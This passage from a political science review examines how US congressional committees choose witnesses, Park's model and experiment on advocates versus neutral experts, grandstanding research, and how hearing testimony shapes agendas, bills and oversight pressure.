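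Committee staff numbers fell sharply in the same year. Ban and colleagues think this may explain why the heavy users did not invite more outside experts to make up for the lost office. All committees lost staff, so the cuts should not distort the comparison unless they affected the two heavy users more.

It is also unclear who the missing witnesses were. The study describes them as technical and scientific witnesses, but its category covers everyone from a university or think tank, so a physicist and a tax policy analyst count the same. The results are good evidence that two committees heard fewer researchers after 1995, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the decline or that the missing researchers were scientists.

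### Whether resources buy a place

*Institutionalized Pluralism* (Grossmann, 2006) cites work by Schlozman and Tierney from the 1980s showing that 99 percent of interest groups tried to take part in congressional hearings. It is harder to tell whether richer groups are more likely to succeed.

Leyden's 1995 article, *Interest Group Resources and Testimony at Congressional Hearings*, addressed who is invited to testify. Ban and colleagues cite it as an example of earlier work on a small selection of hearings over a limited period. *Impact of Interest Group Testimony on Lawmaking in Congress* (Kasniunas 2009) later used lobbying disclosures to identify groups that had tried to testify before House committees between 1997 and 2004, so its data include groups that committees turned down. Groups with more resources were more likely to get access.

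Wealthy groups may find it easier to get invited, but in a separate analysis of testimony to six committees, Kasniunas found that a group's resources made no difference to whether the committee adopted its recommendations. The committee's ideology and partisanship and the experience of its chair mattered instead.

Money is only one kind of resource. Grossmann studied 1,710 organisations in Washington that represent some part of the public, such as a profession or a cause, excluding businesses that lobby for themselves. He argued that policymakers come to treat certain organisations as the natural spokespeople for their group. He therefore expected organisations to become more prominent if they were old and had many members and a large in-house political staff, but expected no benefit from hiring outside lobbyists or setting up a fund for campaign donations. He concluded from data on testimony,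 court cases, regulation and media coverage that this capacity to represent people governs how involved an organisation becomes.

If that is right, organisations that form in response to a new technology are at a disadvantage. They are young and usually have few members, so committee staff looking for someone to speak for the public may think first of an older group that knows less about the subject.

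### How members treat the researchers they invite

In *Scientists in Congress* (2026), Ban, Park and You extended their data to 760,000 witnesses, up to 2022. They also used transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to study how members question witnesses from universities and think tanks, something that invitation counts do not measure. They measured how much each member was grandstanding (using the hearing to send a political message) and how much the member was seeking analytical information.

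Members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, especially when the researchers come from think tanks or the hearing is on a polarised issue. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and ask for less analytical information, particularly when the witness comes from a university. Members whose constituents have less formal education also tend to grandstand more when they question researchers.

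The party difference may partly reflect who invited the witnesses. If Democrats choose most of the university witnesses, Republicans are often questioning the other side's witnesses, whom members of either party have more reason to attack than to learn from. But the results weaken the idea that a committee can become better informed simply by inviting more academics. The researchers' earlier work found that academics offer more testable information than most other witnesses, but at the hearings where the parties disagree most, members are more likely to make speeches at academics than to ask them for that information.

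## Why committees choose advocates over neutral experts

Committees often invite advocates, although they know in advance what an advocate will argue. A committee that only wanted to learn about a subject would mostly invite neutral experts, whose testimony depends on the evidence. In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (2017), Ju Yeon Park proposes that the choice depends on what each kind of witness is worth to the member who invites them. Park modeled the choice mathematically and then had students play it as a game.

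### A committee of two

The committee in the model has a chair from the majority party and one minority member. It advises the whole chamber, which Park treats as a single person who must choose between two policies, A and B. One policy is right and the other is wrong, and at the start everyone considers the two equally likely to be right.

The chair first decides whether to hold a hearing, which takes 0.2 units of time and effort from each member. If there is a hearing, the chair picks two witnesses and the minority member picks one. The chair's advocates always recommend A, and the minority member's advocates always recommend B. A neutral expert recommends the right policy 80% of the time. The chamber hears all three witnesses and then chooses a policy.

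Two numbers determine what the members want:

- q is the political benefit a member gets from each advocate they invite, such as publicity or the approval of supporters. Park also counts as an advocate any opponent whom a member invites in order to criticise them in public, so a chair could earn q by summoning an unpopular executive.
- d is the disagreement between the two members, from 0 to 1. The chair favours A and the minority member favours B. When the chamber makes the right choice, a member gets 1 if it is the policy they favour and 1 − d if it is the other one. A wrong choice gives both members 0.

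If d is 0, both members want only for the chamber to choose the right policy. If d is 1, a member gains only when the chamber chooses their favoured policy and that policy is right.

Each policy is right half the time, so a correct decision is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − d) to a member on average, which simplifies to 1 − d/2. If p is the probability of a correct decision, a member can expect this from a hearing:

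p(1 − d/2) + q × (number of advocates the member invited) − 0.2

### What each witness adds

Without a neutral expert, the chamber can only guess, so p is 0.5. Hearing from one raises p to 0.8 because the chamber follows the expert's advice.

If neutral experts are each independently right with probability 0.8, adding a second one does not make the chamber more likely to be right. Both experts are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, and then the chamber has to guess and is right half the time. The chamber is therefore right with probability 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.8, the same as with one expert. With three experts, the chamber can follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896.

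Park concludes that a committee learns most efficiently from an odd number of neutral experts, but acknowledges that this holds only if both policies seem equally likely to be right. Suppose the chamber thought A had a 60% chance of being right. It would then choose A whenever two experts disagreed, and p would be 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.83, so the second expert would help a little. Real experts also explain their reasoning, so lawmakers can learn from two who disagree. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many experts a real committee should invite.

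Advocates add nothing in this model, however many there are. The chair's advocate recommends A whether A is right or wrong, so a listener who knows this has no reason to change their mind. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that A is right after the advocate recommends it is:

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

Inviting an advocate from each side does not help, because the chamber hears one recommendation for A and one for B whichever policy is right, and p stays at 0.5. If an executive and a critic on a paired panel behaved like these advocates, lawmakers would learn nothing from the hearing about which policy is right.

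This depends on the strong assumptions that the chamber knows exactly which witnesses are advocates and that the advocates have no evidence to present, only a recommendation. In other models, competing advocates can reveal facts that hurt each other's cases, and listeners learn from them.

### When members prefer advocates

A member who invites a neutral expert gives up an advocate and so loses q. If there would otherwise be no neutral expert, the invitation raises p by 0.3, which is worth 0.3(1 − d/2) to each member. If q is higher than 0.3(1 − d/2), both members invite only advocates, which Park calls a grandstanding hearing.

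A panel of three neutral experts requires a much lower q. The chair could replace the two experts they invited with advocates and still rely on the minority member's expert. That would lower p from 0.896 to 0.8, so the chair would lose 0.096(1 − d/2) but gain 2q. The chair therefore keeps both experts only if q is at most 0.048(1 − d/2).

Between these two thresholds, the model predicts one neutral expert and two advocates. Three cases show how the thresholds work:

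- With d = 0 and q = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.048. The panel has one neutral expert. The members want the same thing, but they still use two of the three places for advocates.
- With d = 1 and q = 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.15 and 0.024. Now q is above both, and the panel has no neutral experts.
- With d = 1 and q = 0.1, the thresholds are the same but q lies between them, so one neutral expert returns.

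Disagreement makes a correct decision less valuable to the chair. At d = 1, the chair gains nothing from a correct decision in favour of B, so a neutral expert is worth half as much as at d = 0.

When d = 1 and q = 0.2, the chair still holds a hearing, although nobody will learn anything from it, because the chair's two advocates bring a benefit of 0.4, twice its cost.

When the panel has room for one neutral expert, the chair and the minority member would each prefer that the other invite the expert, because everyone benefits from the information but only the member who invites the expert bears the burden. If d = 0 and q = 0.2, the chair's net benefit is 0.8 if the chair invites the expert and 1.0 if the minority member does.

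Both parties may have open minds about a new technology, which would make d low. But heavy publicity raises q, and once q is above 0.3, even members who agree completely will invite only advocates. Under the model, then, committees will not necessarily seek neutral advice just because a subject is new.

### When the chamber already has a preference

So far the chamber has had no preference between the policies. Park also considers a chamber that shares the chair's preference for A, as might happen when the majority party is united. Suppose this chamber hears from one neutral expert, who recommends B. Choosing B is then worth 0.8(1 − d) to the chamber and choosing A is worth 0.2, so the chamber follows the expert only if d is below 0.75. If d is higher, one expert cannot change the decision, and both members invite advocates.

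At moderate levels of bias, the minority member has more reason to invite a neutral expert, because the chamber will ignore an advocate for B but might listen to a neutral witness who happens to support B. Park infers that the majority is more likely to bring in informative witnesses on new and technical issues, while the minority is more likely to do so on old issues that divide the parties.

In *Committee Chair's Majority Partisan Status and Its Effect on Information Transmission*, Park (2019) extended the model to committees chaired by a member of the minority party, which some US state legislatures have allowed. Without a hearing, a chamber that leans towards A chooses A. A majority chair is happy with that, while a minority chair needs a hearing to have any chance of changing it. Park's purely theoretical result is that, under some conditions, only the minority chair would hold a hearing,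 and the panel would include at least one neutral expert.

### The experiment

Park tested the 2017 model on 135 students at New York University. They played in groups of three, as the chair, the minority member and the chamber. A computer hid a prize in one of two boxes, and the student playing the chamber had to choose which box to open. The chair could hold a hearing first. One type of witness always named the first box, another always named the second, and neutral witnesses named the correct box 80% of the time. The students knew these rules, including how each type of witness would testify.

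Each student kept the same role for 40 rounds but joined a new, anonymous group each round. Three sessions of nine students played each of the game's five versions, or treatments. Students earned about $15 on average, depending partly on their results.

| Treatment | q | d | Chamber | Predicted neutral experts | Average neutral experts | Rounds with a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | Neutral | 1 or 3 | 2.99 | 94% |
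| Benefit | 0.2 | 0 | Neutral | 1 | 1.15 | 97% |
| Disagree | 0.2 | 1 | Neutral | 0 | 0.40 | 98% |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 1 | Neutral | 1 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1 | Favours the chair's policy | 0 | 0.17 | 25% |

Political benefit had the clearest effect. When advocates brought no reward, almost every panel consisted of three neutral experts. When each advocate was worth 0.2, the average number of neutral experts fell to 1.15, even though the members still agreed on policy.

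Adding complete disagreement lowered the average further, to 0.40. This drop was not quite statistically significant when Park compared session averages, with only three sessions per treatment, but it was significant when she counted each committee's decisions separately. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 under complete disagreement raised the average to 0.70, but that increase could easily have been due to chance. A biased chamber led to fewer neutral experts and fewer hearings.

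The chair and the minority member often coordinated poorly, which the averages don't show. In the Benefit treatment, only 51% of hearings had exactly one neutral expert. Another 19% had none, and 26% had two, in which case one of the members had given up an advocate without gaining any information. When there was exactly one, the chair had usually invited them. In the Bias treatment, the chair never invited a neutral expert, but the minority member did in 24% of hearings, more often than the model predicted.

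Park argues that the experiment probably understates the effects, because politicians calculate their political interests more carefully than students do. That may be true if politicians face the same rewards, but the experimenter set the rewards in this study. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives when they have them, but it doesn't estimate how large q is for a real member of Congress.

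The students also had no voters, donors or party leaders to please, and no lasting relationships with one another. A real chair deals with the same ranking member for months or years, and may accept an unwelcome witness now in return for cooperation later. The students knew who was neutral, but committee staff may struggle to decide whether a professor with industry funding is a neutral expert or an advocate.

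The model's witnesses followed fixed rules, so they could not soften their testimony to get another invitation, admit something damaging under questioning or respond to another witness. An executive at a real hearing can do all of these things. The model can help explain why a chair would invite an executive and a critic, but it cannot predict what they would reveal when they testified together.

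### How Park measured grandstanding

In the model, inviting an advocate represents grandstanding in general. Members can also grandstand through their own speeches, which are easier to study because transcripts record them. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park scored about a million statements by committee members for grandstanding, drawn from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016.

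Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. The opposite was a statement that described a situation objectively or sought facts or expert opinion. Online workers who had passed a test compared 3,000 sample paragraphs in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. Their 30,000 comparisons gave each paragraph a score. Park then trained machine learning models to predict those scores from a paragraph's words, and applied them to score every statement from 0 to 100. For 300 paragraphs not used in training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the workers' scores.

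Park expected members to grandstand more when they had little power to make policy, and mostly found that they did. The same member scored higher for grandstanding in the minority than in the majority, by 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points when the other party also held the White House. These differences are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. Members who sat on a powerful committee such as Appropriations, but did not chair it, averaged 47.9 there and 45.4 on their other committees. The gap was similar for committees on foreign affairs and security, where the president has most of the power.

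Chairs' statements scored over 4 points lower on grandstanding than those of ordinary members. Chairs may have less need to make speeches because they can benefit politically by choosing the subject and witnesses, and can also move bills. Members grandstanded more at hearings where many of their colleagues spoke, which Park treats as a sign of public attention. This fits the idea that publicity increases the political benefit of grandstanding.

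After controlling for other differences, Park found slightly less grandstanding on committees where the two parties' voting records were further apart. This fits poorly with the 2017 model, which links more disagreement to more advocates. The conflict may not be serious, because voting records only roughly measure how much members disagree on the subject of a particular hearing. Still, the speech data support the model's account of political benefit better than its account of disagreement.

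The score also treats grandstanding and seeking information as opposite ends of one scale. Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) questioned a similar assumption in *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*. They asked current and former congressional staff to rate information and confrontation separately in exchanges between members and witnesses at oversight hearings from 2007 to 2010. The staff tended to rate confrontational exchanges as slightly more informative, while raters without experience of Congress saw them as much less informative.

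Confrontation is narrower than grandstanding, since a member can also grandstand by praising a friendly witness. But Park relied on online workers, who may have missed the information in some hostile questions. In one of her training examples, the correct "grandstanding" answer was a passage in which a member praised a programme and then asked why the witness had proposed cutting it by nearly 40 percent. That question is plainly political, but the answer could still be useful to a committee. However, Eldes and colleagues measured only whether members presented or asked for facts, so their study does not show that hostile questions get useful answers.

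Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used Park's comparisons in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* to test whether language models can score political texts. Asking a model directly for a score from 1 to 9 worked poorly, because its answers bunched around a few numbers. Small models trained on as few as 1,000 compared pairs matched or beat much larger ones that had only been given instructions. This could make it cheaper to score more recent hearings, although models trained on the workers' judgements would also learn their mistakes.

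### Whether voters reward grandstanding

The political benefit in the model would be more believable if grandstanding helped members win elections. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) compared House members' grandstanding scores in each two-year term with their vote share in the election that followed. When a member's score was one point higher than in their other terms, their vote share was about 0.07 percentage points higher. Most changes between terms were smaller than 4.3 points, and an increase of that size would go with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points, enough to matter only in a very close race.

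Park found no relationship between members' grandstanding in one term and their vote at the end of the previous term, which is evidence against the idea that members grandstand more because they already feel popular. The association between grandstanding and votes was stronger for statements at well-attended hearings, and it disappeared when redistricting had given a member new voters. Both patterns make sense if voters have to hear about the speeches to reward them.

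This evidence is correlational, as Park says. Something else during the same term, such as a change in a member's ambition or a local controversy, could have affected both speeches and votes. Members whose scores jumped by more than 10 points gained 6.6 percentage points on average, several times what her main estimate implies, so most of that gain probably had other causes.

Campaign donors behaved differently from voters. Political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money for companies, unions and other groups, did not give more to members who grandstanded. They gave more to members who were effective at advancing legislation, but effectiveness had no clear relationship with vote share. Park worries that members could please voters with speeches while writing laws that suit organised interests.

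Members who use more evidence-based language in floor speeches tend to be more effective legislators, according to *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026). The finding is based on floor speeches, not hearings, but it suggests that a member who focuses on evidence may get more done without voters noticing.

None of these studies measures q directly. They cover what members say, and inviting an advocate may bring smaller or larger rewards than making a speech. Nobody has compared the election results of chairs who invited advocates with those of otherwise similar chairs who invited neutral experts.

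### Hearings as information for the rest of the chamber

Committee members often seem unmoved by testimony. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) argue in *Information and Congressional Hearings*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, that even if the committee learns nothing, a hearing can inform the rest of the chamber, whose members know less about the subject and will eventually vote on the bill.

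A committee with extreme views might recommend its favourite bill whatever the facts, so the chamber has reason to distrust it. Diermeier and Feddersen show that even such a committee can pass on useful information if hearings reveal some of the truth and take time and resources to hold. Suppose the committee has studied a bill and knows whether it would work. If the bill would work, a hearing is more likely to help the committee's case, so the committee has more reason to hold one. The chamber can then learn something just from whether the committee held a hearing. This also gives an extreme committee a reason to become expert in its subject.

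In Park's model, as in Diermeier and Feddersen's, the chamber makes the final decision. Diermeier and Feddersen treat the committee as a single actor and take the quality of the hearing's information as given. Park's committee has two members who compete over the witness list and decide how informative the hearing will be. Unlike the committee in Diermeier and Feddersen's model, they know no more than the chamber beforehand, so their decision to hold a hearing cannot reveal anything.

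Together, the two approaches suggest that a costly hearing is a useful signal to other lawmakers only if the committee's decision to hold it depends on the facts. In Park's case with complete disagreement and q = 0.2, the chair gains 0.4 from two advocates at a cost of 0.2, so the hearing is worthwhile whatever the facts are. When a subject is popular enough that the publicity outweighs the cost of a hearing, other lawmakers can infer much less from a committee's decision to hold one.

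## How testimony reaches the agenda and the text of bills

Testimony can affect policy without changing any committee member's mind. Coverage of a hearing may prompt other committees to hold their own hearings. A witness may change what lawmakers think an issue is about, and so which committee deals with it. Members may copy or adapt a witness's proposal in a bill. A hearing may also put pressure on regulators, companies and people bringing lawsuits, who can all act without a new law.

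### News coverage and further hearings

A hearing gives reporters an official event with named speakers and often a dispute. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, a study of congressional investigations of the executive branch, argue that reporters favour conflict and official sources, so whatever a committee investigates tends to become news. Hearings that last for weeks can keep a story in the news long enough to reach people who pay little attention to politics. Many investigations still get hardly any coverage.

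Committees have a lot of freedom to choose what they publicise. Kriner and Schickler cite a 2005 complaint by Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman. He said that the Republican-led House Armed Services Committee had heard only five hours of testimony about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq, while the House had earlier heard 140 hours on whether President Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list. Waxman chose a striking comparison to embarrass his opponents, but it is a useful warning against judging how serious a problem is by the number of hearings on it.

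Much of the coverage of a January 2024 Senate hearing with technology executives was about the senators' accusations, according to Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*. The article summarises their *Policy Studies Journal* study of whether members grandstand more at some kinds of hearing than others. They took Park's grandstanding scores for a sample of hearings from 1997 to 2016 and sorted the hearings into three groups: those about a new problem with no proposal attached, those about a proposed bill or regulation, and those about how existing policy was working.

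Scores averaged about 0.65 points higher at hearings on problems than at hearings on proposals, and about 1.4 points higher than at hearings on existing policy. Both differences are small on Park's 100-point scale. Lewallen and colleagues think that members exploring a problem want to stand out from one another in public, while a specific proposal leads them to focus on its likely consequences.

Members also grandstanded more when the subject was the economy, social welfare, education or civil rights, and least when it was science and technology. In an exploratory hearing on a new technology, the format therefore encourages grandstanding, while the subject has tended to discourage it. Lewallen and colleagues suspect that technology is losing this advantage as the parties argue over online speech and recommendation algorithms. Their data end in 2016, before the best-known hearings on those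 subjects, so the study cannot measure whether or how far this has happened.

### Which committee claims the issue

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tracked decades of congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides. They recorded which committee held each hearing (its "venue") and whether the hearing was favourable to the industry or critical of it (its "tone").

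In the 1950s the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dominated hearings on civilian nuclear power. It supported the industry and treated nuclear power mainly as a promising technology to develop. From the late 1960s other committees began to ask about safety and the environment, and hearings became more frequent and more critical. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

Baumgartner and Jones argue that venue and tone reinforce each other. A new committee has different members, who invite different witnesses, and their criticism gives more committees a reason to take an interest. This helps explain why policy on a subject can stay almost the same for decades and then change quickly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. But their history of nuclear power can't isolate the effect of testimony, because rising construction costs and a growing environmental movement were also turning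 people against the industry.

Members often seek seats on committees that matter to their voters, so an agriculture committee attracts members from farming areas. Its members are likely to see a pesticide as something farmers need, while members of a health committee are more likely to see it as a poison. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed several issues through the hearing process and found significant bias in how particular committees treated them. They were most interested in how control over an issue changes. An industry may lose its protection even while its original committee still supports it, if a rival committee redefines the issue and claims part of it.

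There is a limit to what a chair can achieve by choosing witnesses, because another committee can invite a critic the chair kept off a panel.

Strict rules determine which committee considers a bill, but committees have more freedom to explore subjects, including a rival's, at non-referral hearings, which are not tied to a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, argue that ambitious chairs use this freedom to claim new issues for the future and to force a rival committee to act on an issue it has been avoiding, since the rival risks losing control of the issue if it does nothing.

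A committee's claim to a subject can become permanent through the way Congress assigns bills. King (1994) studied the House Commerce Committee's hearings from 1947 to 1990 and concluded that committees gain jurisdiction gradually, as each decision to send them a bill becomes a precedent for the next. The House's formal reorganisations of committees in 1946, 1974 and 1980 mattered less. Hearings help a committee show that it knows a subject before a bill arrives that could be assigned to more than one committee.

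The May 2023 hearing on AI fits what Talbert and colleagues describe, since other committees, such as Senate Commerce, also had a reasonable claim to the subject. A subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, whose members tend to think about liability and legal rights, held the hearing. A different committee might have asked the same three witnesses mostly about technical standards or research funding.

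### From testimony to the text of a bill

Burstein (2014), in *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation*, reports that advocacy had virtually no impact on policy change in his earlier analysis. He suggests that this may be true only of advocacy that appears in print. Advocacy closer to the lawmaking process might matter more, particularly when lawmakers request it, as they do when they invite a witness.

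Burstein and Hirsh tested this idea in a 2007 article by coding the arguments witnesses made about a sample of policy proposals and checking which proposals Congress enacted. Evidence that a proposal would work was most clearly linked to enactment. This is a correlation, and a proposal that really would work may attract both better testimony and more votes.

Kasniunas studied six committees and measured a narrower outcome, whether a committee adopted what a group recommended. She coded testimony from three Congresses (1993–94, 1999–2000 and 2003–04). The groups made real recommendations but had little success in influencing markups. Kasniunas had expected well-resourced groups to have the most influence, especially on politically balanced committees, but money did not help them at this stage.

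Carlson (2025), in *Statutes and Special Interests*, found much more influence. She studied 2,137 witnesses at referral hearings on 108 bills about American Indian affairs, from 1981–82 and 1999–2000. Members of Congress later proposed amendments in language similar, and sometimes identical, to the testimony. Carlson also concluded that advocates' influence at hearings greatly increased a bill's chance of becoming law.

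The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Carlson looked at amendments that members proposed, while Kasniunas looked at what committees adopted, and it is harder to get a change adopted than proposed. The subject probably matters as well, since many bills on Indian affairs concern one tribe's land or water, where the witnesses know the facts and few outsiders have strong views. A technical bill on how to report AI incidents might resemble these cases. A bill to create a licensing agency, with large companies and both parties taking positions, would be more like a typical fight over regulation.

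Neither approach captures influence well when a witness wants to stop a bill, because if the witness persuades a committee to drop it, there is no new text to compare with the testimony. *Beyond descriptive representation* (Carlson, 2022) uses testimony on 266 bills from five Congresses to study how American Indians try to block legislation.

Witnesses now have fewer chances to influence a bill's text by testifying. Lewallen has found that committees hold fewer hearings on legislation than they used to and spend more of their effort on oversight. In an interview with Grossman in *Do congressional committees still make policy*, he said this was less because of partisanship itself than because lawmaking power has become concentrated among party leaders. If leaders write the final bill, a witness who persuades a committee may not affect the text.

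### Pressure outside legislation

Kriner and Schickler measured how investigations affect a president's popularity, a form of pressure that doesn't require a bill. They searched summaries of hearings from 1953 to 2006 and kept 3,507 that included a specific allegation of misconduct by someone in the executive branch. They then compared the number of days of such hearings each month with the president's approval rating, controlling for consumer confidence, major events, war casualties, the early months of a presidency and the previous month's rating.

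Going from no hearing days in a month to 20 reduced approval by about 2.5 percentage points. That increase is nearly two standard deviations, and it lowered approval about as much as an equally unusual fall in consumer confidence. Approval also depends heavily on the previous month's approval, so the loss would grow if the hearings continued.

Unpopular presidents attract more investigations, which could produce the same pattern even if hearings had no effect. Kriner and Schickler therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of hearings but should not affect approval in any other way. They chose the number of days Congress was in session, so their estimate uses only the variation in hearings that can be predicted from session days. Session days may not meet the second condition, because when Congress is in session its members also fight the president over bills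 and budgets, which might lower approval too.

The effect was similar under unified and divided government, and before and after 1974. But the study found no effect for another 9,761 oversight hearings without a specific allegation.

They also wanted to know whether the damage came from the hearings or from the scandals behind them. In April 2011 they recruited 1,167 American adults online and showed them versions of an invented news story about new greenhouse gas rules. The control group read only that the Obama administration was preparing the rules. The others also read that the administration had allegedly abused its powers and that the rules could raise energy prices, and only the source of these claims varied between their versions.

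| Source of the allegation | Change in Obama's approval from the control group's 48% |
|---|---|
| Committee of the Democratic-controlled Senate | −8 points |
| Committee of the Republican-controlled House | −5.5 points |
| "Some political observers" | −1 point |

The last change was too small to distinguish from zero, and the one for the House committee was only borderline significant. The sample was also younger and less Republican than the country. Still, the same allegation did more harm when it came from a committee, and perhaps most when the president's own party controlled it.

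A committee may lend similar weight to a critic of a technology company, although Kriner and Schickler studied presidents, not companies. Their result for ordinary oversight is a reason for caution, because many exploratory hearings on a technology involve no specific allegation of wrongdoing.

In a later book, also called *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler extended their data to nearly 13,000 days of hearings between 1898 and 2014 and argued that investigations can change policy as well as opinion. Some of that influence may come before a hearing starts. Their 2014 article points out that a president who expects an aggressive investigation may change course to avoid one. A company can do the same. If it announces new safety measures a week before its chief executive testifies, the upcoming hearing may have caused the change, and comparing the company's conduct just before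 and just after the hearing would miss this.

Testimony also leaves a public record that regulators and lawyers can use. An executive's answer may show a regulator which documents to request, or contradict what the company later argues in court. Legislation is not always the most important result. With tobacco, lawsuits by US states brought about larger changes in the 1990s than any new federal law did. These effects are hard to count because regulators and lawyers usually have several sources of evidence and seldom explain which one led them to act.

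### When witnesses and laws agree anyway

These effects are hard to measure mainly because a chair may invite witnesses who support what the chair already plans, a problem that Blumenthal's AI proposals also raised. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 200 chairs each hold one hearing, and that testimony never changes anything. The half who want a law choose a supportive panel 90% of the time, and their committees approve a bill 60% of the time. For the other half, the figures are 20% and 10%.

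| | Supportive panels | Bills approved after them | Other panels | Bills approved after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs who want a law | 90 | 54 | 10 | 6 |
| Chairs who do not | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All chairs | 110 | 56 (51%) | 90 | 14 (16%) |

Within each group of chairs, a supportive panel makes no difference to the chance of a bill. The bottom row combines the groups, which makes it look as if a supportive panel raises that chance by 35 percentage points. Researchers studying real hearings cannot easily separate the groups, because they have to guess what a chair wants from earlier bills, votes and speeches.

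Witnesses also choose where to testify. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* reports that environmental groups testify more at hearings on specific bills than at other hearings. If the groups make more effort when a bill has a real chance of passing, their testimony would correlate with success even if it contributed nothing.

For this reason, Carlson's evidence on wording is more convincing than her evidence on enactment. Two people who want the same law are unlikely to write the same sentence by chance. But a group can send its preferred wording to committee staff weeks before the hearing and then repeat it in testimony. In that case, the group influenced the bill, but its testimony may have added nothing.

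### Designs that could separate cause from selection

Researchers could study changes of committee chair. House Republicans generally limit their committee leaders to six years, so some chairs leave at a time set long in advance rather than because of a scandal or an election. Researchers could compare the witnesses and bills before and after such a change with those of committees that kept their chair. However, a new chair also brings new priorities, so the comparison would show the overall effect of changing chairs, not just their choice of witnesses. Researchers could learn more about the effect of witnesses by studying a bill that members reintroduced with the same text under both chairs.

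Last-minute withdrawals by witnesses could provide a better test, because an illness or a cancelled flight has nothing to do with what the chair wants. Researchers could compare hearings that lost a witness this way with similar hearings where everyone attended. The absent witness's written statement would often still reach the committee, so the comparison would mainly test the effect of appearing in person. Finding enough cases would also take a long time.

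Comparing testimony with successive drafts shows at least which ideas entered a bill after it was introduced. Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, used a language model to do this for one bill, the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017. Their method has four steps:

1. Ordinary software compares the introduced and reported versions of the bill. It found 11 differences.
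2. The language model groups or splits these into separate policy changes, which came to nine, and sorts them by type, such as technical or symbolic.
3. The model decides which speeches at the hearing are relevant to each change. With 112 speeches and nine changes there were 1,008 possible pairs, and it kept 96.
4. It scores each remaining pair from 0 to 3 on how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speech added and how closely it matches the new text. The researchers multiply the three scores, so the highest possible result is 27.

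Only 14 pairs scored at least 2 on all three measures. Of the 82 pairs with any match to the new text, 45 matched in how the witness had described the problem, and only one had nearly identical wording. If this pattern is typical, studies that look for copied sentences would miss most of the influence. The method costs about 5 to 10 cents per hearing, so researchers could apply it to thousands.

The nuclear waste case is poor evidence that the testimony had any effect, though. The hearing took place on 26 September 2017, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already approved an amended version of the bill on 28 June. If the reported text came from that vote, the witnesses spoke too late to influence it. The draft also gives two different employers for one of its most influential witnesses. Bosley and colleagues instruct the model to give "the story of influence" before it scores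 anything, which assumes that there was influence. They present the case as a proof of concept and say that the scores still need checking against human judgements.

Researchers could test the method by running it on hearings held after a markup, when testimony cannot have changed the text. Any influence it found would be false. If it found as much influence as it did for earlier hearings, it would only be detecting that witnesses and lawmakers discuss the same subject in similar words.

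Large collections of transcripts now make such checks practical. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. The dataset covers 86 committees and lists each hearing's date, members, witnesses, prepared statements and any bill numbers, which researchers can use to find the matching drafts. It also standardises committee names, which vary in official records, making it easier to follow a committee through a change of chair. LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* describes another project, which has classified about 22,000 hearings by whether they concern problems, solutions or existing policy, and by whether all the witnesses take the same position. With both sources, researchers could check whether one-sided panels are more common when a chair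 has already introduced a bill.

The transcripts have gaps that matter for recent technologies. Some transcripts take years to appear. When Hiray and colleagues collected their data, they could find no transcripts of the 2021 and 2022 hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which does much of the House's work on technology. They attribute this gap to a preference for video records during the pandemic.

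More data will not remove the selection problem either. To demonstrate the dataset, Hiray and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained language models to judge whether each Energy and Commerce hearing favoured fossil fuels. When the market was unusually unsettled, returns on energy shares were slightly higher five and six days after hearings more favourable to fossil fuels, with no clear result at seven days. A rise in oil prices could have affected both the hearings and the shares. The measure also combines what members and witnesses said, so researchers cannot tell from it whose words investors noticed. To isolate the witnesses' effect, they would need to separate the speakers and add the sponsors' earlier bills and lobbyists' letters to committee staff, though many of those letters are private.

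## What seating an executive beside a critic can do

A paired panel could affect lawmaking in at least five ways. To find out which happen, researchers need a comparison, such as a hearing on the same subject where the executive testified without a critic.

### Five possible effects

The critic may widen the range of remedies lawmakers consider. A company seldom proposes a rule that would badly hurt it, so a ban or strict liability may come up only if a critic suggests it. Having a critic there may matter most at hearings without a bill, where corporations have a larger share of the witnesses. Researchers could test this by looking for remedies that the critic raised first and members then took up in questions or bills. If the same remedies were already in members' opening statements or earlier bills, the critic probably added little.

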